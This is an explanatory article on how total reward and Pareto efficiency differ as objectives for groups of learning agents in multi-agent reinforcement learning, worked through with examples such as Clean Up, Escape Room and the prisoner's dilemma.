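# Total reward and Pareto efficiency as objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

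## What do total reward and Pareto efficiency each say about a group of learning agents?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several software agents that learn in a shared environment. Each agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A single agent can be judged by how much reward it collects, but when several agents each have their own rewards, researchers need a way to judge the group. Two criteria recur in the literature. Total reward is the sum of what all the agents collect. Pareto efficiency, a notion from economics, is the condition that no agent could get more without another getting less. The two are related, and papers sometimes treat them as the same, but they can lead to quite different assessments of the same agents.

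### Markov games and social dilemmas

The standard model is the Markov game, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a stochastic game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a separate reward function for each agent. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and a joint policy is one policy for every agent. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode, that is, over one play of the game from start to finish. Many authors discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ between 0 and 1. Because chance may enter both the game and the policies, the quantity of interest is the expected return, written Rᵢ(π) for agent i under joint policy π. The return vector lists these for all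 n agents:

R(π) = (R₁(π), R₂(π), …, Rₙ(π))

Both criteria depend only on this list. Who did the unpleasant work, and who waited for others to do it, matters only to the extent that it affects someone's return.

The choice of criterion matters more when the agents' interests partly conflict. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a game played over many time steps in which individually rewarding behaviour leaves the group worse off than cooperation would. The paper starts from two-player games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player either cooperates or defects. Such a game is a social dilemma if both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, if a cooperator does better with a fellow cooperator than with a defector, if mutual cooperation is better than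 an even chance of exploiting or being exploited, and if players are tempted to defect by greed (exploiting a cooperator pays more than cooperating with it) or fear (against a defector, defecting pays more than cooperating). In a Markov game no single action counts as cooperating, so Leibo and colleagues trained whole policies, some gentle and some aggressive, matched them against each other, and checked whether the returns met the same conditions.

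In that definition, "better for the group" can mean a higher sum of returns or a higher return for every member. The two meanings agree in the symmetric two-player case, where mutual cooperation is better for each player. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the definition to any number of players by comparing the average returns of cooperators and defectors, but an average can rise while one member's return falls. The definition in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires both that the sum of returns go up when an agent switches to cooperation and that all agents prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

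### Three games

In Clean Up, which Hughes and colleagues call Cleanup, agents move around a grid with an apple field in one area and a river in another. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats and no reward for cleaning the river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, and past a certain level no apples grow. Each episode begins just past that level, so at least one agent must clean before any can eat. An agent does best by staying in the field while others clean, but if every agent stays there, none of them gets any reward.

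Commons Harvest originated in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). The agents again collect apples, but there is no river. Apples regrow only near other apples, and faster when more of them are nearby, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if its members hold back. The agents can also fire a beam. In the original version, a hit removes the target from play for 25 steps and changes nobody's reward directly. In the version used in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), firing reduces the shooter's reward by 1 and a hit reduces the target's by 50, so each successful shot lowers the group's total by the worth of 51 apples. Totals from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

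Escape Room is the smallest of the three. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with N agents, a lever, and a door that opens only if at least M agents pull the lever at the same time. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever and earns 10 for being at the open door. (Yang and colleagues also subtract 1 for a fruitless change of position; Mohamed and colleagues subtract only for the lever.) The best total in one episode is 10(N − M) − M. With five agents and three at the lever, as in the version of Mohamed and colleagues, the best total is 17 and the return vector is (10, 10, −1, −1, −1). With five agents and two at the lever, as in *IQ-Flow* (2023), the best total is 28. In the version of Mohamed and colleagues, agents that learn only from their own rewards end up with 0 each, because pulling the lever rewards only other agents.

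### Ranking return vectors

The total reward of a joint policy, or collective return, is

U(π) = R₁(π) + R₂(π) + … + Rₙ(π)

One return vector Pareto-dominates another if no agent gets less under it and at least one agent gets more. A joint policy π is Pareto-efficient if no feasible return vector dominates its own. In notation lightly adapted from *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this means there is no π′ with Rᵢ(π′) ≥ Rᵢ(π) for every agent i and Rᵢ(π′) > Rᵢ(π) for some i.

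Total reward assigns a number to every outcome, so it ranks any two of them, ties aside. Dominance ranks two outcomes only when no agent does worse in one than in the other, which happens less often as the number of agents grows. Suppose each agent is equally likely to get more reward from either of two outcomes, independently of the other agents. One outcome then dominates the other with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/2 for two agents, 1/16 for five, and 1/64 for the seven agents that Mohamed and colleagues put into Commons Harvest. Real rewards are more correlated than this, since some conditions, such as a polluted river, hurt every agent. Still, with more than a handful of agents, dominance will leave most pairs unranked.

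Two other rules come up often. One uses Nash welfare, which is the product, or the geometric mean, of the agents' returns measured from a zero point. The other uses the lowest return, which is that of the worst-off agent.

Take two agents and suppose that the group can reach three outcomes, with return vectors (12, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4).

| Return vector | Total | Product | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|
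| (12, 1) | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| (7, 3) | 10 | **21** | 3 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 16 | **4** |

The first outcome has the highest total, the second the highest product and the third the highest minimum. Pareto dominance does not select among them, because moving from any one to another lowers at least one agent's reward. All three are therefore Pareto-efficient, and they remain so if the group can mix outcomes across episodes. For example, a group that played the first outcome in three episodes out of eight and the third in the other five would average (7, 2.875), just below the second outcome's (7, 3).

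A fourth outcome, (6, 3), would be inefficient because (7, 3) gives the first agent more and the second the same. Yet its total is 9, while the efficient outcome (4, 4) has a total of only 8, so a higher total does not imply efficiency. However, a joint policy with the highest feasible total is always Pareto-efficient, though a Pareto-efficient joint policy does not always have the highest total, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the wider field, points out.

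Pareto efficiency is a weak criterion in familiar games too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and one-sided defection gives the defector 5 and the victim 0. Every outcome except mutual defection is Pareto-efficient, including those in which one player gets everything. Total reward does rank mutual cooperation above exploitation, by 6 to 5, but if the defector got 7 instead of 5, exploitation would have the higher total.

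A Pareto improvement is a change from a stated baseline that leaves no agent worse off and at least one better off. A move from (5, 2) to (7, 3) is a Pareto improvement. A move from (5, 2) to (12, 1) or (4, 4) is not, because each leaves one agent worse off, even though both outcomes are efficient. Unlike efficiency, improvement depends on where the group started.

The same distinction determines whether a situation counts as a dilemma. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, model two foraging animals as simple learners on a line of sites. Both start at one end, which has a small reward, and neither knows about a larger reward at the other end. Each explores at a fixed rate, and they split the reward of any site they share. Often both explore or both stay put, when they would collect more in total if one explored and the other stayed. Wolfe and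 Plotkin call a situation a collective dilemma if some alternative has a higher total reward, and a Pareto dilemma if that alternative also gives each learner more. They focus on cases where the learners are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own behaviour alone, and where the better alternative is stable against small adjustments. Most of these are only collective dilemmas. If both are exploring, the one that stops must give up the distant reward and usually ends up with less.

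When Wolfe and Plotkin let each learner signal that it had found the far reward, the signal removed between 45 and 100 per cent of the Pareto dilemmas in which both learners explored, depending on how far ahead the foragers looked. It removed only 8 to 29 per cent of the merely collective dilemmas, where the better outcome raises the total but leaves one learner worse off. Two learners on a line are very different from Clean Up, so these percentages should not be expected to carry over. The explanation is more general. Self-interest can lead agents to an outcome they both prefer, but it gives the loser no reason to go along with an outcome that only raises the total.

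### Training, selecting, reporting

Researchers can use a criterion in three ways: as the reward on which agents train, as the score for choosing between training runs or settings of a learning algorithm, and as the measure of success they report. Papers do not always distinguish these uses.

Yang and colleagues, for instance, reject training on a global reward because it scales badly to large populations and self-interested parties may not adopt it. Their agents each pursue their own return and learn to reward one another for help. Yet the success they report in Escape Room is that the group reaches the global optimum, meaning the highest total reward. Hughes and colleagues likewise train each agent on its own reward, less a penalty for inequality between agents, and plot the collective return. Both practices are fine, but it would be wrong to say that these agents maximise total reward.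 Each agent is trained on its own objective, and the designers hoped that this would produce a high total.

Selection is the easiest of the three to overlook because it happens before the published results. Mohamed and colleagues describe theirs in unusual detail. Each of their agents learns from its own reward plus a term for how the others are faring. They tried many settings on three random seeds, chose the best once by collective return and once by Nash welfare, then froze both choices and trained them afresh on eight new seeds. In Clean Up, the agents selected by collective return could read the others' true rewards, while those selected by Nash welfare had to estimate them. A study that selected only by collective return would have reached a different conclusion about which method is better, and its readers would have had no way to tell.

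The total fits all three places easily because it is a single number, but Pareto efficiency fits them badly. It gives a researcher no basis for choosing between two efficient runs, and in a game the size of Clean Up nobody can list the feasible return vectors to check that a run is efficient. Perolat and colleagues argued in 2017 that no single number adequately tracks a group with mixed incentives, and proposed four metrics. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) makes the same argument, giving high inequality as an example of what one number can hide, and also uses four metrics, the first of which is the sum of rewards.

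### Where the terms blur

In this literature, "efficiency" can mean total reward. Perolat and colleagues call total reward the utilitarian metric and also "Efficiency", so a group described as "efficient" may have a large total reward without being Pareto efficient. Huh and Mohapatra define Pareto efficiency correctly but then write that it "focuses on maximizing overall welfare", which they gloss as the sum of all the agents' utilities. This is wrong because a Pareto-efficient outcome need not have the largest sum. The outcomes (12, 1) and (4, 4) are equally Pareto efficient, but their sums are 13 and 8. Huh and Mohapatra correctly warn that Pareto optimality leaves fairness aside, but they make the same mistake when they attribute this to the pursuit of a maximal sum.

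Other papers blur the two objectives more subtly. *Social Optimum Equilibrium Selection for Distributed Multi-Agent Optimization* (2023) introduces Pareto optimality as the name for a profile of actions that maximises social welfare, on the grounds that no player could then gain without another losing. Such a profile is indeed Pareto efficient, but a reader could easily take this for a definition, and a profile can be efficient without maximising welfare. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) aims to maximise a weighted sum of utilities, with a positive weight for each agent. Maximising such a sum over all feasible outcomes does yield an efficient one, but which one depends on the weights, and the title doesn't indicate that anybody had to choose them.

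Some of this looseness may come from cooperative problems, where it does no harm. If all n agents receive the same reward, every return vector has the form (x, x, …, x), with total nx. A vector with a larger x has a higher total and dominates any vector with a smaller x, so the outcomes with the highest total are also the Pareto-efficient ones. Garrido-Merchán makes this point about such problems, which game theorists call common-payoff games, and adds that the remaining difficulty is coordination, because several joint policies may be equally good and agents that decide separately must still settle on the same one.

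## Does the highest total reward leave every agent better off?

The highest total reward does not always leave every agent better off. A joint policy that achieves it is Pareto-efficient, which means that no agent could gain without another losing, but some agents may still do worse than they would have done without cooperation. Judging whether an agent is better off requires comparing its reward with what it would have received anyway, but both criteria compare an outcome only with the others that the group could reach.

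### From the highest total to efficiency

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose π has the highest feasible total but is not Pareto-efficient. Then some feasible π′ gives every agent at least as much as π and gives at least one agent more. Adding up the returns,

U(π′) = R₁(π′) + … + Rₙ(π′) > R₁(π) + … + Rₙ(π) = U(π)

so π did not have the highest total after all. The argument relies on just one property of the sum, which is that it rises whenever one agent's return rises and the others stay put. *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards* (2019) gives the same proof for any function of the agents' average rewards that has this property. The product of the returns has it as long as they are all positive. The lowest return does not: it is 4 for both (4, 4) and (4, 6), although (4, 6) dominates.

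The proof also holds only if the maximum is taken over everything the group could do. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proposes that agents with mixed motives should converge to a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium if one exists. It calls the equilibrium with the highest total reward a stricter goal, on the grounds that such an equilibrium is always Pareto-optimal. That is true only in comparison with other equilibria. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so it has the highest total among equilibria, yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Similarly, if one of twenty training runs has the highest total, none of the other nineteen dominates it, but a joint policy that no run found might.

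The converse fails in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each either stays on course or swerves. In the version in *Reinforcement Learning*, both get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does; if only one swerves, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. The outcome (7, 2) is efficient, because 7 is the most the first driver can ever get and every other outcome gives it less. But its total is 9, and the total when both swerve is 12. (Nor is the outcome with the highest total stable. A driver who expects the other to swerve gains 1 by staying on course.)

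Trained agents rarely hit the exact maximum, so an approximate version is useful. Let U* be the highest feasible total and suppose that U(π) is within ε of it. If π′ is a Pareto improvement on π, then

U(π′) ≤ U* ≤ U(π) + ε

and the improvement adds at most ε to the total. Nobody loses in a Pareto improvement, so no single agent can gain more than ε either. If five agents in Escape Room average 16 per episode where the best is 17, then any change that harms none of them is worth at most 1 to the whole group. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which trains one policy on the feedback of several parties, proves a related result for Nash welfare: a policy whose Nash welfare is nearly maximal is approximately Pareto-efficient.

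A researcher can use the bound only if they know U* or an upper limit on it. They can work out U* with simple arithmetic in Escape Room, but not in Clean Up. Also, an ε that is small relative to the group's total reward may be large relative to one agent's reward. If the best outcome is (99, 1), then (99, 0) is within one per cent of the highest total, but the second agent loses its entire reward.

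### Equal weights select one efficient point among many

The efficient return vectors together form the Pareto frontier. Total reward selects a point on it by giving every agent the same weight, but a designer could equally maximise

w₁R₁(π) + w₂R₂(π) + … + wₙRₙ(π)

for any other positive weights, and the proof above would again show that the result is efficient.

Every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the agents' returns if the agents can mix joint policies by a shared random draw, but may not otherwise. Before an episode, all the agents see the same random number, which determines the joint policy they play. Garrido-Merchán describes this as broadcasting a shared random seed to the policies, and notes that the agents can then no longer execute their policies independently. The draw lets the group achieve any weighted average of the return vectors it could achieve before.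 The set of feasible return vectors is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Any point on the frontier of a convex set lies on a line (a plane, for three agents) that has the whole set on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line gives the weights, and no feasible vector has a higher sum under them. The weights can be chosen so that none is negative, and so that all are positive if the group mixes finitely many joint policies.

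Suppose the earlier outcomes (12, 1), (7, 3) and (4, 4) are compared by a weighted sum, with weight w on the first agent's reward and 1 − w on the second's. The sum is highest at (4, 4) when w is below 1/4, at (7, 3) when w is between 1/4 and 2/7, and at (12, 1) when w is above 2/7. Equal weights therefore select (12, 1). If (7, 2.5) replaces (7, 3), neither of the other outcomes dominates it, so it is efficient without mixing, but no value of w gives it the highest weighted sum. With mixing it is not efficient, because the earlier mixture of (12, 1) and (4, 4) averages (7, 2.875).

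A designer who maximises total reward, weighting every agent equally, chooses one point on the Pareto frontier, perhaps without realising it. Doubling the scale of one agent's reward has the same effect on that choice as doubling its weight, so equal weights need a justification other than efficiency.

Mixing outcomes never raises the highest total reward. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) explains that the expected total of a mixture is a weighted average of the totals of the unmixed outcomes, so one of those outcomes always attains the maximum. Mixing can still change how the reward is divided among the agents.

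### Better off than what?

Suppose two agents divide ten apples. Every division that uses all ten, including (10, 0), is Pareto efficient and has a total reward of 10. When the only issue is how to share a fixed amount, both criteria require only that the agents use all of it.

A baseline changes this, because a Pareto improvement must leave each agent at least as well off as at the baseline. This holds even for the weak form in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), which doesn't require any agent to gain. If the two agents would have had two apples each without an agreement, then (8, 2) is a Pareto improvement and (10, 0) is not.

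Every Pareto improvement raises the total reward, but the total can also rise when some agents lose, as long as the other agents' gains add up to more than those losses. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a healthy person who donates a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's life is worth more than the donor's loss, so the donation raises the sum of welfare even though it leaves the donor worse off.

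### A prisoner's dilemma with a larger temptation

In standard notation, Garrido-Merchán's Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player R = 3 if both cooperate and P = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5, the temptation, and the other player gets S = 0. These are Axelrod's values, which *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) also uses. The table compares T = 5 with T = 8.

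| Behaviour | Returns per round, T = 5 | Total | Returns per round, T = 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | (3, 3) | **6** | (3, 3) | 6 |
| One always exploits the other | (5, 0) | 5 | (8, 0) | **8** |
| They take turns exploiting | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | (4, 4) | **8** |
| Both defect | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 |

With T = 5, the total is highest when both players cooperate, and each then gets more than under mutual defection. With T = 8, one-sided exploitation has a higher total than mutual cooperation. Compared with mutual defection, it raises the total from 2 to 8 but lowers the victim's reward from 1 to 0, so it is not a Pareto improvement. It is still Pareto efficient, because no behaviour gives the exploiter more than 8.

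Taking turns also has a total of 8, and it gives each player an average of 4, which is more than either gets from mutual defection or mutual cooperation. So once the players can alternate, or toss a shared coin, mutual cooperation is no longer Pareto efficient. But the total is 8 whether the players take turns or the same player is exploited in every round. Maximising the total therefore does not favour taking turns, and a table of totals would not show which arrangement a learning algorithm had found.

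Turn-taking looks the same as exploitation within a single round and differs only in each player's average return over many rounds. When players take turns, discounting gives a small advantage to whoever exploits first. With γ = 0.9, that player's discounted average is about 4.2 per round and the other's is about 3.8.

The usual definition of a social dilemma excludes the case T = 8, so it seldom appears in the social dilemma literature. One of the conditions that Leibo and colleagues adopt is 2R > T + S, which requires T to be below 6 when R = 3 and S = 0. Axelrod (2000) explains that authors add this condition so that mutual cooperation is better than coordinated alternation, and Xu and colleagues read it as the group's preference for mutual cooperation over one-sided defection. The two readings are equivalent, because T + S is the total under exploitation and half of it is what each player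 averages by alternating. Together with R > P, the condition makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest total. In a two-player matrix game that meets the definition, the highest total therefore leaves both players better off than mutual defection, but only because the definition excludes the games where it would not.

The condition guarantees less in a Markov game. Leibo and colleagues apply it to the returns of policies they class as cooperative or defecting, and they point out that these classes need not cover every possible policy. Some other pair of policies could therefore have a higher total return but give one agent a low return.

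A few papers have studied the excluded games. In *Cooperation and Coordination in the Turn-Taking Dilemma*, Neill examines a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players achieve the highest total by taking turns defecting, and stresses that they must then coordinate precisely, since it is no longer enough for both to be nice. Stark (2010) complains that research on cooperation has mostly overlooked games in which S + T is the highest total (S + T > max(2R, 2P)), and proposes calling them "partial cooperation dilemmas". Turn-taking is a Pareto-efficient solution in these games when players meet repeatedly.

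Simple learners can find this solution. *How individuals learn to take turns* simulates a prisoner's dilemma with R = 0, P = −200 and S = −300. When T is 100, the learners settle on mutual cooperation. When T is 500, they learn to alternate, which gives each player an average of 100 per round. The game is small, and its two players choose based on the previous round. In a large Markov game, agents whose policies cannot condition on earlier episodes have no comparable way to track whose turn it is.

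### Who pulls the lever?

Escape Room has the same structure with more agents. In the five-agent version where the highest possible total is 17, the three agents at the lever get −1 each if the roles never change. They would each get 0 if no one ever pulled the lever. A joint policy with the highest total can therefore leave most of the agents worse off than if no one had cooperated.

Mohamed and colleagues observe that the cost stays with the agents at the lever unless they take turns over many episodes. Under a full rotation, each agent spends three episodes in every five at the lever and two at the door, and averages

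(2 × 10 − 3 × 1) / 5 = 3.4

The total is still 17 per episode, and every agent now gets more than 0, so rotation is a Pareto improvement on no cooperation. Rotation and fixed roles are both Pareto efficient, but rotation is not a Pareto improvement on fixed roles, because the two agents that used to leave every time drop from 10 to 3.4.

With rotation, an agent needs to exit in only one of every eleven episodes to break even. If it is at the lever in a fraction q of episodes and at the door in the rest, it averages 10(1 − q) − q = 10 − 11q, which is at least 0 as long as q is at most 10/11. Three agents could break even in this way while the other two averaged 8.5 each. This would be a Pareto improvement, since nobody would be worse off than without cooperation and two agents would be better off, but few people would call the result fair.

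Rotation depends on the shared random draw to coordinate the agents. If each agent instead decides independently, going to the lever with probability 3/5 and to the door otherwise, exactly three agents go to the lever only about 35 per cent of the time, and the expected total from a single attempt is about 6.5.

Escape Room fits the definitions of a social dilemma awkwardly. In a two-agent version that needs one agent at the lever, if pulling counts as cooperation and going to the door as defection, then T = 10, S = −1, R = −1 (both pull and nobody leaves) and P = 0. These payoffs violate 2R > T + S, and even R > P, but easily satisfy Stark's condition. Mohamed and colleagues use a looser definition, in which a game is a social dilemma if individually best policies give every agent a lower return than some cooperative joint policy would. Escape Room meets that definition if the agents rotate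 roles, but not if the roles are fixed, because the three at the lever would then be better off under the selfish policies.

Small details of the rewards can determine whether an outcome is a Pareto improvement. In Clean Up, cleaning carries no reward or penalty. An agent that only cleans while the others eat gets 0, the same as it would get if nobody cleaned and no apples grew. Dividing the agents into cleaners and eaters is therefore a Pareto improvement over the collapse of the apple field, even though the cleaners gain nothing from it. If each act of cleaning carried a penalty of a hundredth of an apple's reward, the cleaners would be worse off than under the collapse, and the division would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

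Rotation works in Escape Room because the agents are interchangeable. Interchangeable agents can take any joint policy with total U* and assign its roles by a shared random draw, which gives each agent an expected reward of U*/n. No baseline that gives every agent the same expected reward can exceed that. So in a symmetric game, there is always a way to reach the highest total that leaves no agent worse off than under such a baseline, though other ways of reaching it may not. If the agents differ, every way of reaching the highest total may leave some agent worse off. For example, if three of the five agents in Escape Room were physically unable to reach the door, every joint policy with a total of 17 would leave those three at −1, and rotation could not change that.

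### When reward can change hands

Moving from a lower total reward to the highest one can leave every agent better off if agents can transfer reward to one another. Suppose that any agent can give away any amount of its reward and that the recipient gains exactly what the giver loses. Then a joint policy is efficient if and only if its total reward is the maximum, U*. If the total of π falls short of U* by g > 0, the n agents could switch to a joint policy with total U* and arrange transfers so that each agent i ends up with Rᵢ(π) + g/n. These amounts add up to U*, and every agent has more than it had under π, so π is not efficient. The earlier proof shows the converse, that a joint policy with the highest total is efficient.

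In Escape Room, the two agents that leave could each pay 3, which would give each of the three at the lever 2. The return vector would become (7, 7, 1, 1, 1), which still has a total of 17 and gives every agent more than 0. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 8, if the defector pays the victim more than 3 and less than 5, both players do better than under mutual cooperation. But if the winners don't make these payments, the losers are worse off than they would be with returns of 0 in Escape Room or mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

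The assumption that a unit of reward is worth the same to giver and recipient is standard in one branch of economics. *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) explains that in markets with transferable utility, a competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient and also maximises the sum of utilities with equal weights, because payments cancel out when the utilities are added. In general, the weights that correspond to a competitive equilibrium are inversely proportional to how much each person values an extra unit of money. They are equal in these markets because the model makes that value the same for everyone, so a competitive equilibrium in another kind of market may not maximise the equally weighted sum.

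Payments must also arrive in full. If a fifth of every payment were lost, the two agents' payments of 3 each would leave the three at the lever with 0.6 each instead of 1, and the total would drop to 15.8. The group would have to choose between the highest total without compensation and a lower total with no agent below 0.

Agents also need a reason to pay, because once the door is open, an agent standing at it does best to keep its 10. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proves that for any strategy profile with the highest total, there is a payment plan that sustains it as an equilibrium. The proof uses a modified game in which every player's utility is the total. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that the state with the highest total stays Pareto-efficient under any balanced incentives,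 since payments between agents leave the total unchanged. But it treats individual rationality, the condition that no participant lose by taking part, as a separate constraint, which a balanced budget does not guarantee.

Learning environments do not have these features unless somebody builds them in. In the standard forms of Escape Room, Clean Up and Commons Harvest, no action lets an agent give reward away. The beam in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Commons Harvest destroys reward without giving any to another agent. Other researchers have added reward transfers or, like Yang and colleagues, let agents learn to reward one another. Such an addition makes reward transferable in the sense of the proof only if the amount one agent receives is deducted from another's return. If the lever agents in Escape Room each receive an incentive of 2 and nobody's return falls, the returns add up to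 23 in a game that can produce only 17. The agents may well learn to cooperate, but the incentive is a subsidy from the designer rather than compensation from the winners.

If the environment enforced a contract, agents could not avoid payment by leaving. The contract would still have to allow large enough payments, here at least 1 to each agent at the lever, and collect them from agents that have reward to give. An agent at the door has earned nothing until the lever agents have taken their loss, so if agents can pay only from reward they already hold, the lever agents can be compensated only afterwards.

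## Why is total reward the usual objective, and what does training on it produce?

Total reward is the usual score for a group of learning agents because it can be calculated for any game and several arguments favour it. But agents trained on this shared reward often learn badly, and can end up with a lower total than if each had given extra weight to its own reward.

### From one metric among four to the standard score

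Perolat and colleagues introduced Commons Harvest in 2017 with four metrics, one of which was total reward. A year later, Hughes and colleagues kept three of them (total reward, equality and sustainability) and added a fourth for Clean Up, the number of waste cells the agents cleaned. Their text describes total reward as an average over players, but their formula divides the sum by the length of the episode. Both versions rank groups in the same game the same way, but totals from different papers may be on different scales.

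Hughes and colleagues scored agents on total reward but gave four reasons for not training on it. They wanted to explain how cooperation emerges among individuals, and a shared objective assumes that cooperation. A shared reward also credits agents with rewards they had nothing to do with, and this problem gets worse as the group grows. In realistic settings, privacy may prevent a designer from seeing everyone's rewards. And agents that learn together from a group reward adapt too closely to one another, so they may do badly with new partners. Only the problem of misplaced credit is relevant to whether training on total reward would achieve a high total. The researchers did add a small group reward when they needed reliable cooperators to confirm that Clean Up is a social dilemma.

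*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) covers methods as different as guilt, gifts and binding contracts, and finds agreement across the methods for agents with mixed motives that collective return is important. Some papers report the average per agent instead of the total, which is equivalent. There was little agreement on what else to report. The review lists only three later papers that used the equality and sustainability metrics, and most of the other measures it describes suit a single game or mechanism, such as how often agents give gifts.

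A recent benchmark, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), follows the same pattern. It provides standard learning algorithms and nine social dilemma games that run fast on graphics processors. For each game it reports the return and one count of cooperative behaviour, such as water tiles cleaned in Clean Up or apples left on the map in Commons Harvest. None of these counts shows how the agents divided the reward.

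Total reward is probably the usual objective partly because it is convenient. A benchmark needs a measure that applies to every game, and a count of cleaned tiles applies only to games with a river. Many of the field's tools also come from work on team games, in which all agents receive the same reward and, as Du and colleagues note, there is only one thing to measure. Two of the algorithms in *SocialJax*, MAPPO and VDN, come from that work.

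### The case for the total

One argument for using total reward is that it reveals a tragedy of the commons, in which agents ruin a shared resource because each takes what is profitable for itself. Guo and colleagues trained agents on their individual rewards in the open version of Commons Harvest and got a return of 67, compared with 420 for agents trained on a common reward. In Clean Up, the returns were 0 and 970. The total also includes losses that narrower measures omit. In one experiment by Hughes and colleagues, agents protected the apples by fining those that took too many. The group ate more apples but lost a great deal of reward to the fines, and only the total included that loss.

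Total reward can be used to detect harm only when the harm lowers the sum. If one agent takes apples that others would have eaten, and none go to waste, the total does not change. Interpreting the total also requires a comparison, since a return of 67 would not look disastrous if nobody had reached 420.

A second argument for total reward is that it treats agents alike. The return vectors (12, 1) and (1, 12) both add up to 13, so no agent counts for more because of who it is. This is not a reason to prefer the sum to the product or the lowest return, which also stay the same when two agents swap returns. Unlike them, the sum counts an extra unit of reward the same whether it goes to the agent with the highest return or the lowest. That is equal treatment only if a unit of reward means the same thing for every agent.

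The third argument applies when a shared random draw assigns the agents to roles before each episode, with every assignment equally likely. Each agent's expected return is then U/n, however unequal the roles are, so every agent ranks joint policies by their expected total return, and individual interests don't conflict with the group's.

The economist John Harsanyi made a more general version of this argument in the 1950s. He imagined an impartial observer who chooses between societies and has an equal chance of occupying any position in the chosen one. An observer who maximises expected utility will choose the society with the highest average utility, which for a fixed population is also the one with the highest total.

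The argument holds only if every agent can play every role, the draw actually takes place, and agents either care only about their expected return or play often enough for luck to even out. In the five-agent Escape Room, each agent averages 3.4 under such a draw but has a three-in-five chance of getting −1 in any single episode. Over 100 independent draws, its average has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so luck matters much less. Harsanyi's utilities already include people's attitudes to risk, whereas an apple in Clean Up is worth 1 because a programmer chose that number. An observer who wanted above all to avoid the worst position would instead rank societies by their lowest return, a measure that Du and colleagues attribute to the philosopher John Rawls.

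The last argument is that a group can first make the total reward as large as possible and then decide how to divide it. Like the compensating payments in Escape Room, this requires that reward can be transferred without loss and that someone does transfer it. The argument suits a company that owns a fleet of warehouse robots and doesn't mind how reward is divided among them.

The argument that total reward can be maximized first and divided later is less convincing when the agents are still learning, because the rule for dividing the reward affects what they learn to produce. Suppose seven agents know that all apples will be pooled and shared equally. Each agent then gets a seventh of an apple for every apple picked, whoever picks it. Dividing the reward equally afterwards therefore makes each agent's objective the average of all the returns, as common-reward training does.

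### How common-reward training works, and where it goes wrong

In common-reward training, each agent chooses its actions from what it can observe, and the environment calculates a separate reward for each agent. The training program then gives every agent the sum or average of these rewards in place of its own. Each agent compares the shared rewards that followed an action with what it had predicted. If the difference, called the advantage, is positive, the agent makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it is negative, less likely. Over many episodes, every agent adjusts its policy in the direction that seems to raise the same shared reward.

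Giving every agent the total reward removes the motive to exploit others. An agent that takes an apple another would have eaten gains nothing, and an agent that cleans the river benefits from every apple that grows as a result. If a joint policy has the highest possible total, no agent can gain by departing from it.

But agents can also get stuck at a much lower total. Guo and colleagues found that in their version of Clean Up, at least three agents must clean before apples will grow. If all seven stay in the field, the total doesn't change when one agent starts cleaning, or when a second joins it. More apples would increase both agents' reward, but neither gets any signal that cleaning helps.

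The more general difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which action by which agent produced a reward. In the basic case described by Du and colleagues, one agent acts usefully while another acts unhelpfully, and both receive the same reward. Agents also struggle to tell a teammate's exploratory actions from chance events in the environment. Limited vision makes credit assignment harder. In *SocialJax*, an agent sees only an 11 × 11 window, so an agent at the river may receive reward for apples it never saw anyone eat.

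Suppose the returns of n agents vary independently between episodes, each with variance σ², and one agent must detect a small improvement in its own harvesting. If it is trained on the sum of rewards instead of its own, the variance rises from σ² to nσ², so it needs about n times as many episodes to detect the improvement, or seven times as many with seven agents. This is only a rough guide, because real returns are not independent. But for an action such as cleaning, whose benefits go mostly to others, an agent's own reward may contain no useful signal, while the sum contains a faint one.

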